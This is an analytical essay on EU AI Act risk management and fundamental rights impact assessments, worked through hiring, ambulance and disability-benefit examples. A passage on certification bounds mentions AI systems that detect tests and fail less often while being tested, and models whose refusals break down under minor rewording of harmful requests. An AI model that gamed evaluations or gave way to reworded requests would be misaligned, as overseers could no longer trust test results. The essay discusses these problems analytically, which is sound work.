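Small tests can easily miss the problem. In a test on 1,000 qualified applications, 200 of them from people over 50, the tool would on average wrongly reject 18 of the 200 and 42 of the other 800. But with 18 errors in 200, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5 and 14 per cent, and a standard significance test would not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the groups. With 2,000 applications in the same proportions, it would. A provider that tests on 1,000 could therefore accurately report "no statistically significant difference by age"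 even though the tool treats older people worse.

The provider must also decide who counts as qualified. If it relies on recruiters' past judgements, and those recruiters undervalued older people, the test will treat some qualified older applicants as unqualified and count the tool as correct when it rejects them. A larger sample won't fix this, but it might help to have new assessors judge the applications with any clues to age removed.

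### The order of controls

Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then to control the risks it cannot eliminate, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. VDE describes the draft's hierarchy of controls in almost the same order, with inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. It credits this order to standards and says Article 9 sets none. That claim seems too strong, although the article leaves more room for argument about what is feasible.

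A provider need not try every new method from a research laboratory, because the draft equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental work.

For the hiring tool, safe design could mean retraining the model on better data or removing features that reveal age. As a protective measure, the provider could build a queue into the software so that a recruiter rereads rejected applications before any refusals are sent. For information, it could add a page to the manual advising employers to reread rejections.

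Rereading best illustrates the reason for the order. If it catches half of the wrong rejections, they fall from 600 to 300. But if rereading is only advised, and employers handling half of the applicants skip it, the total is 450, or 4.5 per cent, and the tool fails the criterion on totals after all. A queue that employers can't switch off prevents them from skipping it, though it can't ensure that a tired recruiter reads carefully.

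### What remains

Suppose the provider chooses the built-in queue, and rereading catches half of the errors in both age groups.

| | Over-50s | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong rejections before rereading | 180 (9%) | 420 (5.25%) | 600 (6%) |
| Wrong rejections after rereading | 90 (4.5%) | 210 (2.625%) | 300 (3%) |

The tool now passes the criterion on totals, with 3 per cent against a limit of 4, but still fails the criterion on equality. An older applicant remains about 1.7 times as likely as a younger one to be wrongly rejected, because a control that removes the same share of errors from both groups doesn't change the ratio between them.

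A different definition of equality would have changed the result. The gap between the two rates has halved, from 3.75 to 1.875 percentage points, so the tool would pass a rule allowing a gap of two points. The provider could also compare the shares of qualified applicants who get through, which are 95.5 per cent for the over-50s and 97.4 per cent for the others. The ratio between them is 0.98, which looks like near-perfect fairness. Because all these figures describe the same 300 people, a provider has plenty of room for risk hacking.

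The provider has to revise its controls even though the total is acceptable, because the ratio is too high and Article 9 requires an acceptable residual risk for each hazard as well as overall. If retraining lowers the error rate for over-50s from 9 to 6.5 per cent, the tool makes 130 errors in that group and still makes 420 among the others. Rereading halves these to 65 and 210. The total is then 275 and the ratio is 1.24, so the tool passes both criteria.

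The provider could also meet both criteria with less work, by leaving the over-50s' rate of wrong rejections at 4.5 per cent and relaxing the rereading for everyone else until their rate rises to 3.6 per cent. The ratio would fall to 1.25, and the total of 378 wrong rejections would still be below 4 per cent. But this would be a much worse result, because the tool would wrongly reject 78 more people and the change would help nobody. The duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible should rule this out, which is a good reason not to treat the criteria as the whole test.

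To evaluate the overall residual risk, the provider considers the hazards together. A 57-year-old applicant with a career break and a foreign degree may lose points for all three. Each hazard might be acceptable on its own even though applicants with all three do badly. The provider will see this only if it tests for combinations, and the samples for those tests are very small.

### The file and monitoring after release

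The risk management file holds the records and documents that the process produces, including the test plan. For the hiring tool, it should let an outsider trace the age problem from the first suspicion about the training data to the final ratio of 1.24. It should also show when the provider set its criteria, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the limit of 1.25 came before the results. VDE adds that the provider must disclose the residual risks in the instructions for use, and may not sell the system if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

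After release, the provider collects information, reviews it and acts on it. A hiring tool is harder to monitor than most medical devices because doctors usually see the patients a device injures, while employers only have records of how the people they hired performed. To find wrongly rejected applicants, the provider could ask employers to have recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications every few months. Otherwise it may have to rely mostly on complaints, which these applicants are unlikely to make because they don't know the tool made a mistake.

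Monitoring is also of little use if nobody acts on it. *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes AI medical device risk files that contain every expected document, but whose monitoring plans have little effect on decisions about retraining.

### NIST and ISO/IEC 42005

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe it, an organisation *governs* AI risk by assigning responsibility, *maps* the context and the people affected, *measures* likelihood and impact, and *manages* the risks through controls and monitoring. A separate profile covers generative AI, including problems such as confabulation, in which a model confidently states false things. Both employers and providers could use the framework. It sets no level of tolerable risk and has no equivalent of Article 9's rule against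 selling a product whose residual risk is unacceptable. An organisation could apply all four functions to the hiring tool, record a ratio of 1.7 and still keep selling or using it.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, mainly on how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals and society. An assessor using it would therefore ask early on what happens to older people who keep failing to get interviews. The standard complements the product-safety procedure, and some of its questions are similar to those deployers answer when they assess effects on rights.

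A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI within an organisation, is not meant to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, as ETUC notes. Part of the difference is whose risk counts. General risk management, as in ISO 31000, deals with threats to an organisation's own objectives, so a discrimination lawsuit would count as a risk, but discrimination against an applicant who never sues might not. CEN-CENELEC states that its draft, by contrast, is not for managing risks faced by organisations.

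It is uncertain how well any of these procedures works. Irigoyen and colleagues find that current methods of AI risk assessment are often theoretical or specific to one field, and that they have not been thoroughly tested across different kinds of organisation.

### Where the method strains

Counting errors works less well for rare failures, because the count may be zero. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the provider can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, but a rate just under that would still affect almost 100 of 10,000 applicants. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm lists the possible consequences and uses them to decide on controls. This avoids inventing a probability, but it gives no guidance on how much control is enough.

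**Harms that build up.** The procedure estimates risk per decision or adds up decisions over a year, so it can miss what happens to one person over many applications. A qualified woman of 57 might apply to five employers that all use the tool. If its errors were independent, her chance of five wrong rejections would be 0.045^5, or about one in five million. But the tool assesses much the same career history each time. If the same feature of that history triggers every error, and the recruiters miss it every time, the chance is close to 4.5 per cent. The error rate per application is the same in both cases, but repeated errors may shut her out of a trade rather than lose her a single interview.

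The draft could be clearer about harms of this kind. In February 2026 ETUC described a standard covering risks that could affect markets and society at large, and said a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope published in May refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could still treat repeated exclusion as a serious interference with rights, but it would have to think of tracking people across employers, which data protection law may make difficult.

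Many providers will build hiring tools on a general-purpose language model bought from another company. They can't inspect or change its training data, which would be the most direct way to remove the age hazard, so they have to rely on testing, filtering and further training. The AI Act obliges the model's developer to give documentation to companies that build on it, but a document written for thousands of products is unlikely to cover how a school certificate from 1985 affects the model's output. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version, and the provider then has to check whether its 6.5 per cent figure still holds.

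**Systems that change after release.** Some tools keep learning in use. A hiring tool, for example, might learn from which of its top-ranked applicants recruiters invite to interview. If it shows recruiters few older people, it gets little evidence that older people do well, and may rank them lower still. Even if a tool never changes, its performance can drift as applicants change, for example when they start using AI to write their applications.

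BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* already offers guidance on risks from drift, continuous learning and autonomy in medical devices that use machine learning. DIN's *Medical devices* states that this guidance does not modify the ISO 14971 process. Keeping the same process seems right for drift, where the main remedy is to repeat the tests often enough. Continuous learning is harder, because by the time the provider has finished testing one version, employers may be using another. The provider can hold back each update until it has been retested, or limit how far the tool may adjust itself, but either choice gives up some of the benefit of learning.

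**Agents with open-ended tasks.** An AI agent carries out a goal in many steps and chooses its own means. An employer might instruct one to fill twenty job vacancies by Friday. The agent could write advertisements, search the web for information about applicants, message them, rank them and send refusals. The draft's procedure depends on the provider being able to work out the hazards from a stated purpose, but an instruction to fill vacancies permits far more sequences of actions than anyone could list.

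The provider can make the task smaller by removing some of the agent's permissions. An agent without access to email can't send refusals, and one that can't search the web won't find an applicant's medical history there. Removing permissions is safe design in the draft's sense, and it leaves a set of actions that the provider can test. It also makes the agent less useful, so competition will push providers to keep permissions in place.

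Before release, Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so the less predictable an agent is, the more of its risks a provider can plausibly say it could not have foreseen. A regulator could reply that unpredictability is itself a foreseeable hazard, and that a provider that cannot predict what its agent will do has not shown that the residual risk is acceptable. If that argument fails, only monitoring after release would catch those risks, once the agent had already harmed someone.

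## What counts as acceptable risk

Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who decides or what level is acceptable, so a provider can follow every step and still not know when to stop reducing risk. The draft European standard, in iTeh's sample, "does not specify acceptable risk levels" either. Its table of contents puts the policy for setting acceptable-risk criteria under "management responsibilities", so the company's own managers would decide what is acceptable. Annexes cover evidence for the criteria and interference with fundamental rights, but they are informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

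The draft requires the criteria to be objective, but a company that writes down a limit before testing meets that requirement whether the limit is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

### Five tests and one ambulance service

Suppose an ambulance service wants software that listens to emergency calls and decides which are life-threatening. Classifying emergency calls is a listed use in Annex III, so the software is high-risk. The service receives 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, and its human call handlers wrongly put 100 of them (5 per cent) in the slow queue. The software would miss 60 (3 per cent). Its provider could improve it in three steps:

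| Measure | Missed calls a year | Yearly cost | Cost per missed call avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks every call | 60 → 40 | €200,000 | €10,000 |
| Doctors relabel old recordings for retraining | 40 → 30 | €3 million | €300,000 |
| A much larger model replaces the first | 30 → 28 | €10 million | €5 million |

The simplest test is a numerical ceiling on missed calls. If a regulator set it at 1 per cent, or 20 missed calls, the provider could not sell the tool even with all three measures in place, and the service would keep its handlers, who miss 100 calls. If the regulator set the ceiling at 4 per cent, the provider could sell the tool at once and would have no reason to add even the cheap second model.

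Another test compares the tool with the people it replaces. The tool passes this test without any improvement, because it misses 60 calls where the handlers missed 100. But a lower average can hide a group of callers who are worse off. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 callers have a strong foreign accent, and that the tool misses 15 of them where the handlers missed 10. The tool then raises errors by half for this group, even though it halves errors for the other callers. The comparison also becomes harder over time, because after a few years nobody at the service will have sorted calls without the software.

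A provider that had to reduce risk as far as feasible would take all three measures and reach 28. The last €10 million would prevent two missed calls, but the service might do more good by spending it on ambulance crews. Taken literally, this test could also defeat the tool's purpose. The provider could miss no calls by marking every call as urgent, but then no ambulance would be free for the worst ones. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* cites a similar example from ISO's guidance on medical devices, in which a manufacturer could make an electrosurgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer worked. EU medical device law avoids this result by requiring manufacturers to reduce risk only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

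A reasonableness standard takes cost into account. Courts in common-law countries already apply one in negligence cases, where they weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and the effect of those precautions on the usefulness of the activity. Suppose the health ministry values each missed call avoided at €200,000. If the provider only had to take measures whose benefits exceed their costs, it would have to adopt the second model but not the relabelling, which costs €300,000 per call. Under a stricter standard, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a provider may omit only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The provider would then have to relabel, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit, but could leave out the larger model, which costs 25 times its benefit.

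The last test is the state of the art, which is roughly what competent providers do now. If most rivals use a second model and none relabels recordings, the provider can stop at 40 missed calls. If relabelling becomes normal next year, the provider will have to reduce missed calls to 30.

| Test | What the provider must do | Missed calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 per cent | Keep the tool off the market | 100 |
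| No worse than the handlers | Nothing more | 60 |
| State of the art | Add the second model | 40 |
| Cost against benefit | Add the second model | 40 |
| ALARP | Add the second model and relabel | 30 |
| As far as feasible | Take all three measures | 28 |

The 1 per cent ceiling is the strictest rule in the table and leads to the most missed calls. A regulator that sets a ceiling therefore needs to know how well people do the job now, and a provider that exceeds the ceiling should be able to cite human performance in its defence.

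### Which test Article 9 contains

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from medical device law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe what happened when the Commission interpreted that phrase strictly. In 2010 it objected to ISO's medical device standard, which treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and so let manufacturers consider costs. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for device certifiers reported that it had become unclear when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the cost analysis in a separate document. In practice, state-of-the-art precautions came to count as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything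 possible.

The European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", that providers reduce them "as far as technically feasible", and that they weigh precautions against the system's benefits. The final text, in the European Commission's consolidated version, keeps technical feasibility but omits "reasonably" before "judged" and does not mention benefits. It still leaves some flexibility, because measures must be "appropriate and targeted" and the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce.

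Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this text as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In traditional safety regulation, ALARP sorts risks into three bands: those that are intolerable whatever the benefit, those that are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable, and those too small to regulate. Teichmann matches these bands to the Act's bans, its high-risk duties and its minimal-risk category. On this reading, the provider of a high-risk system must keep reducing risk until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If the risk is still unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures, the provider should not release the system.

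On this reading, the acceptable level of risk falls as technology improves. A bias that nobody can remove today may be tolerable, but not once other companies have a working method for removing it. Teichmann thinks that a residual bias causing systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable even if removing it would be expensive, because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. The provider of the ambulance software would therefore have to deal with the errors for callers with foreign accents, even though the tool outperforms the handlers on average.

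This framework lets providers stop reducing a risk at some point but requires them to explain why they stopped there. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also favour ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), partly because of how some practitioners treat graver risks. These practitioners require the burden of a precaution to outweigh its benefit by a wider margin before a provider may omit it, which suits rare but catastrophic harms.

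The legal basis is less secure. Article 9 mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion. Teichmann also equates ALARP with "as far as possible", a phrase that remains in the Act's rules on systems that keep learning, but the Commission rejected that equation for medical devices. If Ebers is right that the Act does not allow risks to be weighed against benefits, a provider cannot defend a residual risk by pointing to the lives its product saves. Until a court decides, the provider of the ambulance software would be wise to add the second model, relabel the recordings and document why it declined the larger model.

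Any test that weighs costs also needs a value for the harm. Even the figure of €200,000 for a missed call is open to dispute, and many rights have no agreed unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the Act, concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes have to, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Assessors can avoid prices by ranking harms as low, medium or high, but then they can't calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost.

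### Proving that a failure rate is low enough

A numerical limit on risk is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The developer then samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, which an outside body can check without seeing the system's inner workings. The idea comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour.

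The simplest calculation of this kind counts trials without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a rate of p or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

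(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the result is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 2,995. When p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p, so a rate of one in a billion requires about three billion. The ambulance service would take about eight weeks to collect 299 life-threatening calls and a year and a half to collect 2,995.

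This test often rejects good systems. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the ceiling, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow for one failure, but this raises the number of trials needed to 473. A provider may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the tool passes. A tool with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in twenty attempts, so a pass means little unless the provider discloses every attempt.

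If there are failures, the rule must also specify how to treat uncertainty. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can use either the upper or the lower end of an estimate. After 3 misses in 300 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 2.6 per cent. If the ceiling is 1 per cent, the tool passes on the lower figure and fails on the upper one.

Levy and Perl use a more elaborate method called RoMA. The tester starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the tester can calculate how often they would exceed a dangerous level, even if none did in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this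 for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

RoMA starts from correct answers and measures how easily small changes upset them, so it does not measure how often the system is wrong. Ambulance software that missed 3 per cent of clear calls, but whose answers never changed because of noise on the line, would get an excellent result. The method also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. When they don't, testers can sometimes transform them to fit, but this often fails for language models reading text with typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl also leave out deliberate attacks and fairness, so their certificate could not have shown whether the hiring tool treats older applicants acceptably.

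The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from earlier studies. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test with typing errors, it estimated 94.44 and 93.94 per cent when the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84, although the scores were not normally distributed. These estimates are accurate enough to check a ceiling of a few per cent, but not one of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as that ceiling.

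Levy and Perl nevertheless apply the aviation figure to their main example, an emergency braking system for cars. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs, but they do not calculate a failure rate for any actual system. They note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the test needs ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)^2), or about 2.3 × 10^18, images. At a million images a second, it would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and might keep safe systems off the market.

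### When the bound does not hold

All these calculations apply only to the conditions of the test. If the ambulance service tested its software on calls from adults in one city, the result would not cover children or rural callers. Small differences can matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent after minor changes to the form of the request.

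The trials must also be independent. If a tester makes 299 recordings by adding different background noises to 30 calls, they provide much weaker evidence than 299 separate calls. Random sampling can also miss a narrow weakness. If the software fails every time a caller speaks a dialect that occurs in one call in 2,000, a test of 299 calls has an 86 per cent chance of including no such caller. The overall failure rate may be below 1 per cent even though the rate for people who speak the dialect is 100 per cent.

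The formula also makes a more basic assumption, that p is the same in testing and in use. If a system can recognise a test and fails less often during it, the measured failure rate will be too low, and extra trials will make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Call-sorting software is unlikely to do this, but it is a real concern with frontier models. Developers of those models usually set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, instead of failure rates.

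To deal with changing conditions, Levy and Perl propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback when inputs fall outside the tested range. For example, the ambulance software could pass a call to a human handler when the line is unusually noisy. They would also require a new test after every significant update. Neither precaution would help against a system that can detect when it is being tested.

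### Who should draw the line

Engineers can tell the ambulance service what it would cost to go from 40 missed calls to 30, but they aren't trained to decide whether the public should pay for it. The Commission has called judging the acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility", in a passage on the precautionary principle that Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote. Yet in the AI Act the legislators wrote only "acceptable", and the Commission asked the standards bodies to fill in the details. Those bodies have drafted a standard that lets the provider set the level, and the provider saves money by accepting more risk.

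*The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the law, argues that many of the Act's key provisions delegate regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. Fraser and Bello y Villarino have similar doubts about the standards bodies, which consist mostly of people from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money or status to take part in setting standards. Relying on the state of the art does not solve this, because leading companies largely decide what it is. Google, for instance, announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. Competition between leading companies can therefore lower the standard for everyone if the legal test is what those companies do.

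Palumbo (2025) makes a constitutional version of the argument in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*. The EU Court of Justice's 1958 Meroni doctrine limits the powers that the legislature may hand to other bodies, and similar limits apply to what it may delegate to the Commission. Under this case law, the legislature must itself balance interests in controversial matters and lay down the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. For example, it must decide what powers coast guards have to detain people they intercept at sea. Palumbo argues that the duties to manage "systemic risk" in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may break these rules because they leave companies and the Commission to interpret undefined values such as "civic discourse" and weigh them against people's rights.

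Palumbo's argument concerns the largest models and platforms, and it is weaker against Article 9. Health, safety and fundamental rights have a more settled legal meaning than civic discourse. A provider also judges its own product, as manufacturers of lifts and toys have long done, and can't impose its judgement on other companies. The democratic objection still applies, because the people who make emergency calls have no say in how many missed calls the provider will accept.

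Companies should not be left to choose acceptable error rates in private just because legislators may need engineers to tell them what is achievable. Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that legislators lack the expertise to choose a rate for ambulance software, let alone for every other high-risk system, but legislators can consult engineers. Aviation's figure of one in a billion came from decades of expert discussion, and the industry committed to it publicly. Levy and Perl want a similar process for AI, but admit that it will be harder in areas such as emergency response, which have no agreed failure rate and no long record of accidents from which to derive one.

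A stronger reply is that a figure fixed in the Act would soon be out of date. Ebers, though critical of the Act, believes that it gives authorities enough tools to correct its faults as they implement it. But regulators can specify acceptable risk and remain flexible, because the Commission can issue and revise guidelines, and an authority that sets a ceiling can change it when better methods appear.

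The provider's judgement is also not final, because authorities can demand its file and reject its reasoning, and courts can do the same when someone sues. Judges have long experience of deciding what precautions were reasonable, and unlike companies they have the constitutional standing to weigh one person's interests against another's. But the duties for listed uses begin only in December 2027, and case law may take many years to develop. Lawsuits also come only after harm, and a caller in the slow queue may never learn that the software made a mistake. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that courts struggle with trade-offs in the design of complex systems.

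Regulators could make the choice of acceptable risk public while leaving providers most of their flexibility. After consulting the people affected, they could publish a default level of acceptable risk for each common use and let providers depart from it if they published their reasons. For ambulance software, the default might start from the call handlers' current error rate and add a duty to reduce the risk further, to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The provider would still choose its own methods, and patients' groups could challenge the figure before the ambulance service installed the software.

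## Assessing effects on fundamental rights

A provider can measure how often its software makes mistakes, but it usually can't see how a mistake affects the person concerned. If a tool wrongly rates a disabled man as fit for work, the harm depends on whether an official notices, how long an appeal takes and what he lives on in the meantime. The agency that uses the tool is better placed to know. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out these rights, which include privacy, equal treatment, social security and access to a court.

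### Which deployers owe an assessment

Article 27 requires an assessment for systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

The supermarket that ranks job applicants does not have to carry out an assessment under this article, because it is a private company that provides no public service. A city council that bought the same tool would have to. The distinction makes some sense, because an applicant rejected by one supermarket can try another, while a disabled person has only one benefits agency to apply to, though it makes less sense if most large employers buy the same tool. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025),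 a summary by Spanish consumer advocates, criticises the duty's limited scope.

### A disability benefits agency

Suppose a public agency handles 16,000 claims for disability benefits a year and buys a tool that reads medical records and proposes a level of disability. Article 27 requires six entries in its assessment:

| Required content | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool proposes a level of disability and a caseworker decides |
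| Period and frequency of use | Every new claim from January 2028 |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, especially those whose illness comes and goes, and relatives who depend on their income |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals, late payments, leaks of medical data |
| Human oversight | Caseworkers read the file and can change the proposed level |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Interim payments during appeals, a complaints line, a manager who can suspend the tool |

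The fourth entry requires the most work. Suppose the provider's documents give an error rate of 3.9 per cent, meaning that the tool rates that share of eligible claimants as ineligible. The rate is 12 per cent for people with fluctuating conditions such as multiple sclerosis, whose records from a good month can understate their illness, and 3 per cent for everyone else. One in ten eligible claimants in the provider's test data had a fluctuating condition, but three in ten at this agency do. Of the agency's 10,000 eligible claimants, the tool therefore wrongly rates 570 as ineligible, 360 with fluctuating conditions and 210 others. The provider's average would predict 390.

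The agency can also find out what happens after these errors. Suppose caseworkers correct a third of them, so that 380 people receive a wrongful refusal. If 40 per cent of those people appeal and win after nine months, 152 get their money late and 228 never get it. The provider's tests could not have produced these figures. The 228 won't appear in the agency's complaints records, so it would have to re-examine a sample of refusals to estimate how many there are.

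The agency doesn't have all the information it needs either. It can't calculate the 570 unless the provider discloses the separate error rates. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), recommends that deployers check, as part of the assessment, whether providers have given them all the information the Act requires. A deployer may also never learn the outcome of its work. One asylum body told FRA that it uses an AI system to help send reports to the security authorities and gets no feedback.

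In similar cases, the benefits agency may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must update its entries if it considers that any of them is out of date, for example because staff cuts have halved the time caseworkers spend on each file. The duty to update depends on the agency's own opinion, so an agency that never checks how its caseworkers work may never update anything.

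After completing the assessment, the agency sends a notification, including the filled-in template, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The agency does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must give up the tool. According to FRA, a summary of the findings goes into the public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents when they need them for their work.

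### The overlap with data protection

The benefits agency will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it processes medical records on a large scale. The two assessments overlap but differ in what triggers them and what they must cover.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
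|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-risk processing of personal data | First use of a listed high-risk AI system |
| Who owes it | Any organisation that decides why and how to process the data | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six entries |
| Views of affected people | Sought where appropriate | Optional |
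| Role of the authority | The organisation must consult it first if a high risk remains | The deployer notifies it of the results |

The original Article 27 required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. The amended version lets deployers refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves the benefits agency from describing its medical records twice, but it may narrow the assessment. In an advisory note for the Commission's research department, the law professor Alessandro Mantelero argues that assessors who start from data protection tend to justify their decisions in its terms and pay little attention to other rights (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). An agency could show that it stores medical records securely and deletes them on time without considering how wrongly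 refusing benefits affects the claimant.

### The Commission's template and Mantelero's model

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment, together with a notice explaining who must carry one out and when. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the order of the list in Article 27, and the AI Office wrote it with input from FRA. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it, and the Commission will also offer it as an online tool. The duty to carry out the assessment begins on 2 December 2027.

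Mantelero had already proposed elements for such a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). His later note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), gives a full method for research projects that seek EU funding, though it is not official guidance. The assessor rates each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. Rijo explains that the rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to reverse.

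*DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form for organisations that owe both assessments, uses the same four factors. Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of harm, while gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm determine its severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall rating. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software that rates four indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

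The designs differ mainly in their starting point. Article 27's list, which the Commission's draft follows, moves from the process to the people and then to the harms, with no separate step for going through the rights one by one. Mantelero's method is built around the rights, and his note includes examples from 35 articles of the Charter. This makes it harder to overlook a right, but the work takes longer. The combined form runs to 64 pages, and one FRA interviewee working in public benefits already felt they were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines.

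The organisation of one consultant in FRA's study uses a questionnaire that covers 50 fundamental rights, but it first establishes what the system does and where, so that the assessor can skip the rights that don't apply. This is a sensible compromise, and the Commission could do something similar by listing the rights most often at stake in each kind of use. FRA's interviews show that assessors need this kind of guidance, and FRA has asked for it.

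### What assessors overlook

FRA's researchers conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. They asked about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in five fields: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, although more of them thought about discrimination than in FRA's 2020 study.

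Respondents often did not mention the right closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, five of the eight respondents from providers and deployers raised bias without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection, but none mentioned the right to social security.

Finding a problem did not always lead to action. One deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but changed no process or policy. Assessments of the same system could also conflict. A deployer of software that rates prisoners' risk of violence or reoffending said two audits had found no bias, while an expert said it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings. FRA does not settle which was right.

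Many interviewees relied on human oversight to catch any other problems. One, whose organisation both makes and uses a tool that classifies claimants' health, admitted that an official might just press the button and accept the tool's suggestion. FRA found little evidence that organisations had tested whether their precautions worked. FRA (2025) called human oversight "not a blanket solution" when it announced the report, because reviewers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes. The oversight entry in the benefits agency's assessment should therefore cover both caseworkers' power to correct wrong proposals and how often they do so.

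FRA interviewed too few people to show how common these failings are across Europe. In law enforcement, for example, it interviewed one provider and two deployers. The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before any official template existed, so some organisations may have improved since. And people can protect a right without naming it. One provider in public benefits spoke of claimants losing income, which is much of what the right to social security is meant to prevent. But organisations that agree to discuss their risks with a rights agency may be more careful than average. The study is fairly good evidence of what assessors overlook, but provides little evidence of how many people the systems harm.

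### Scores and the legal test

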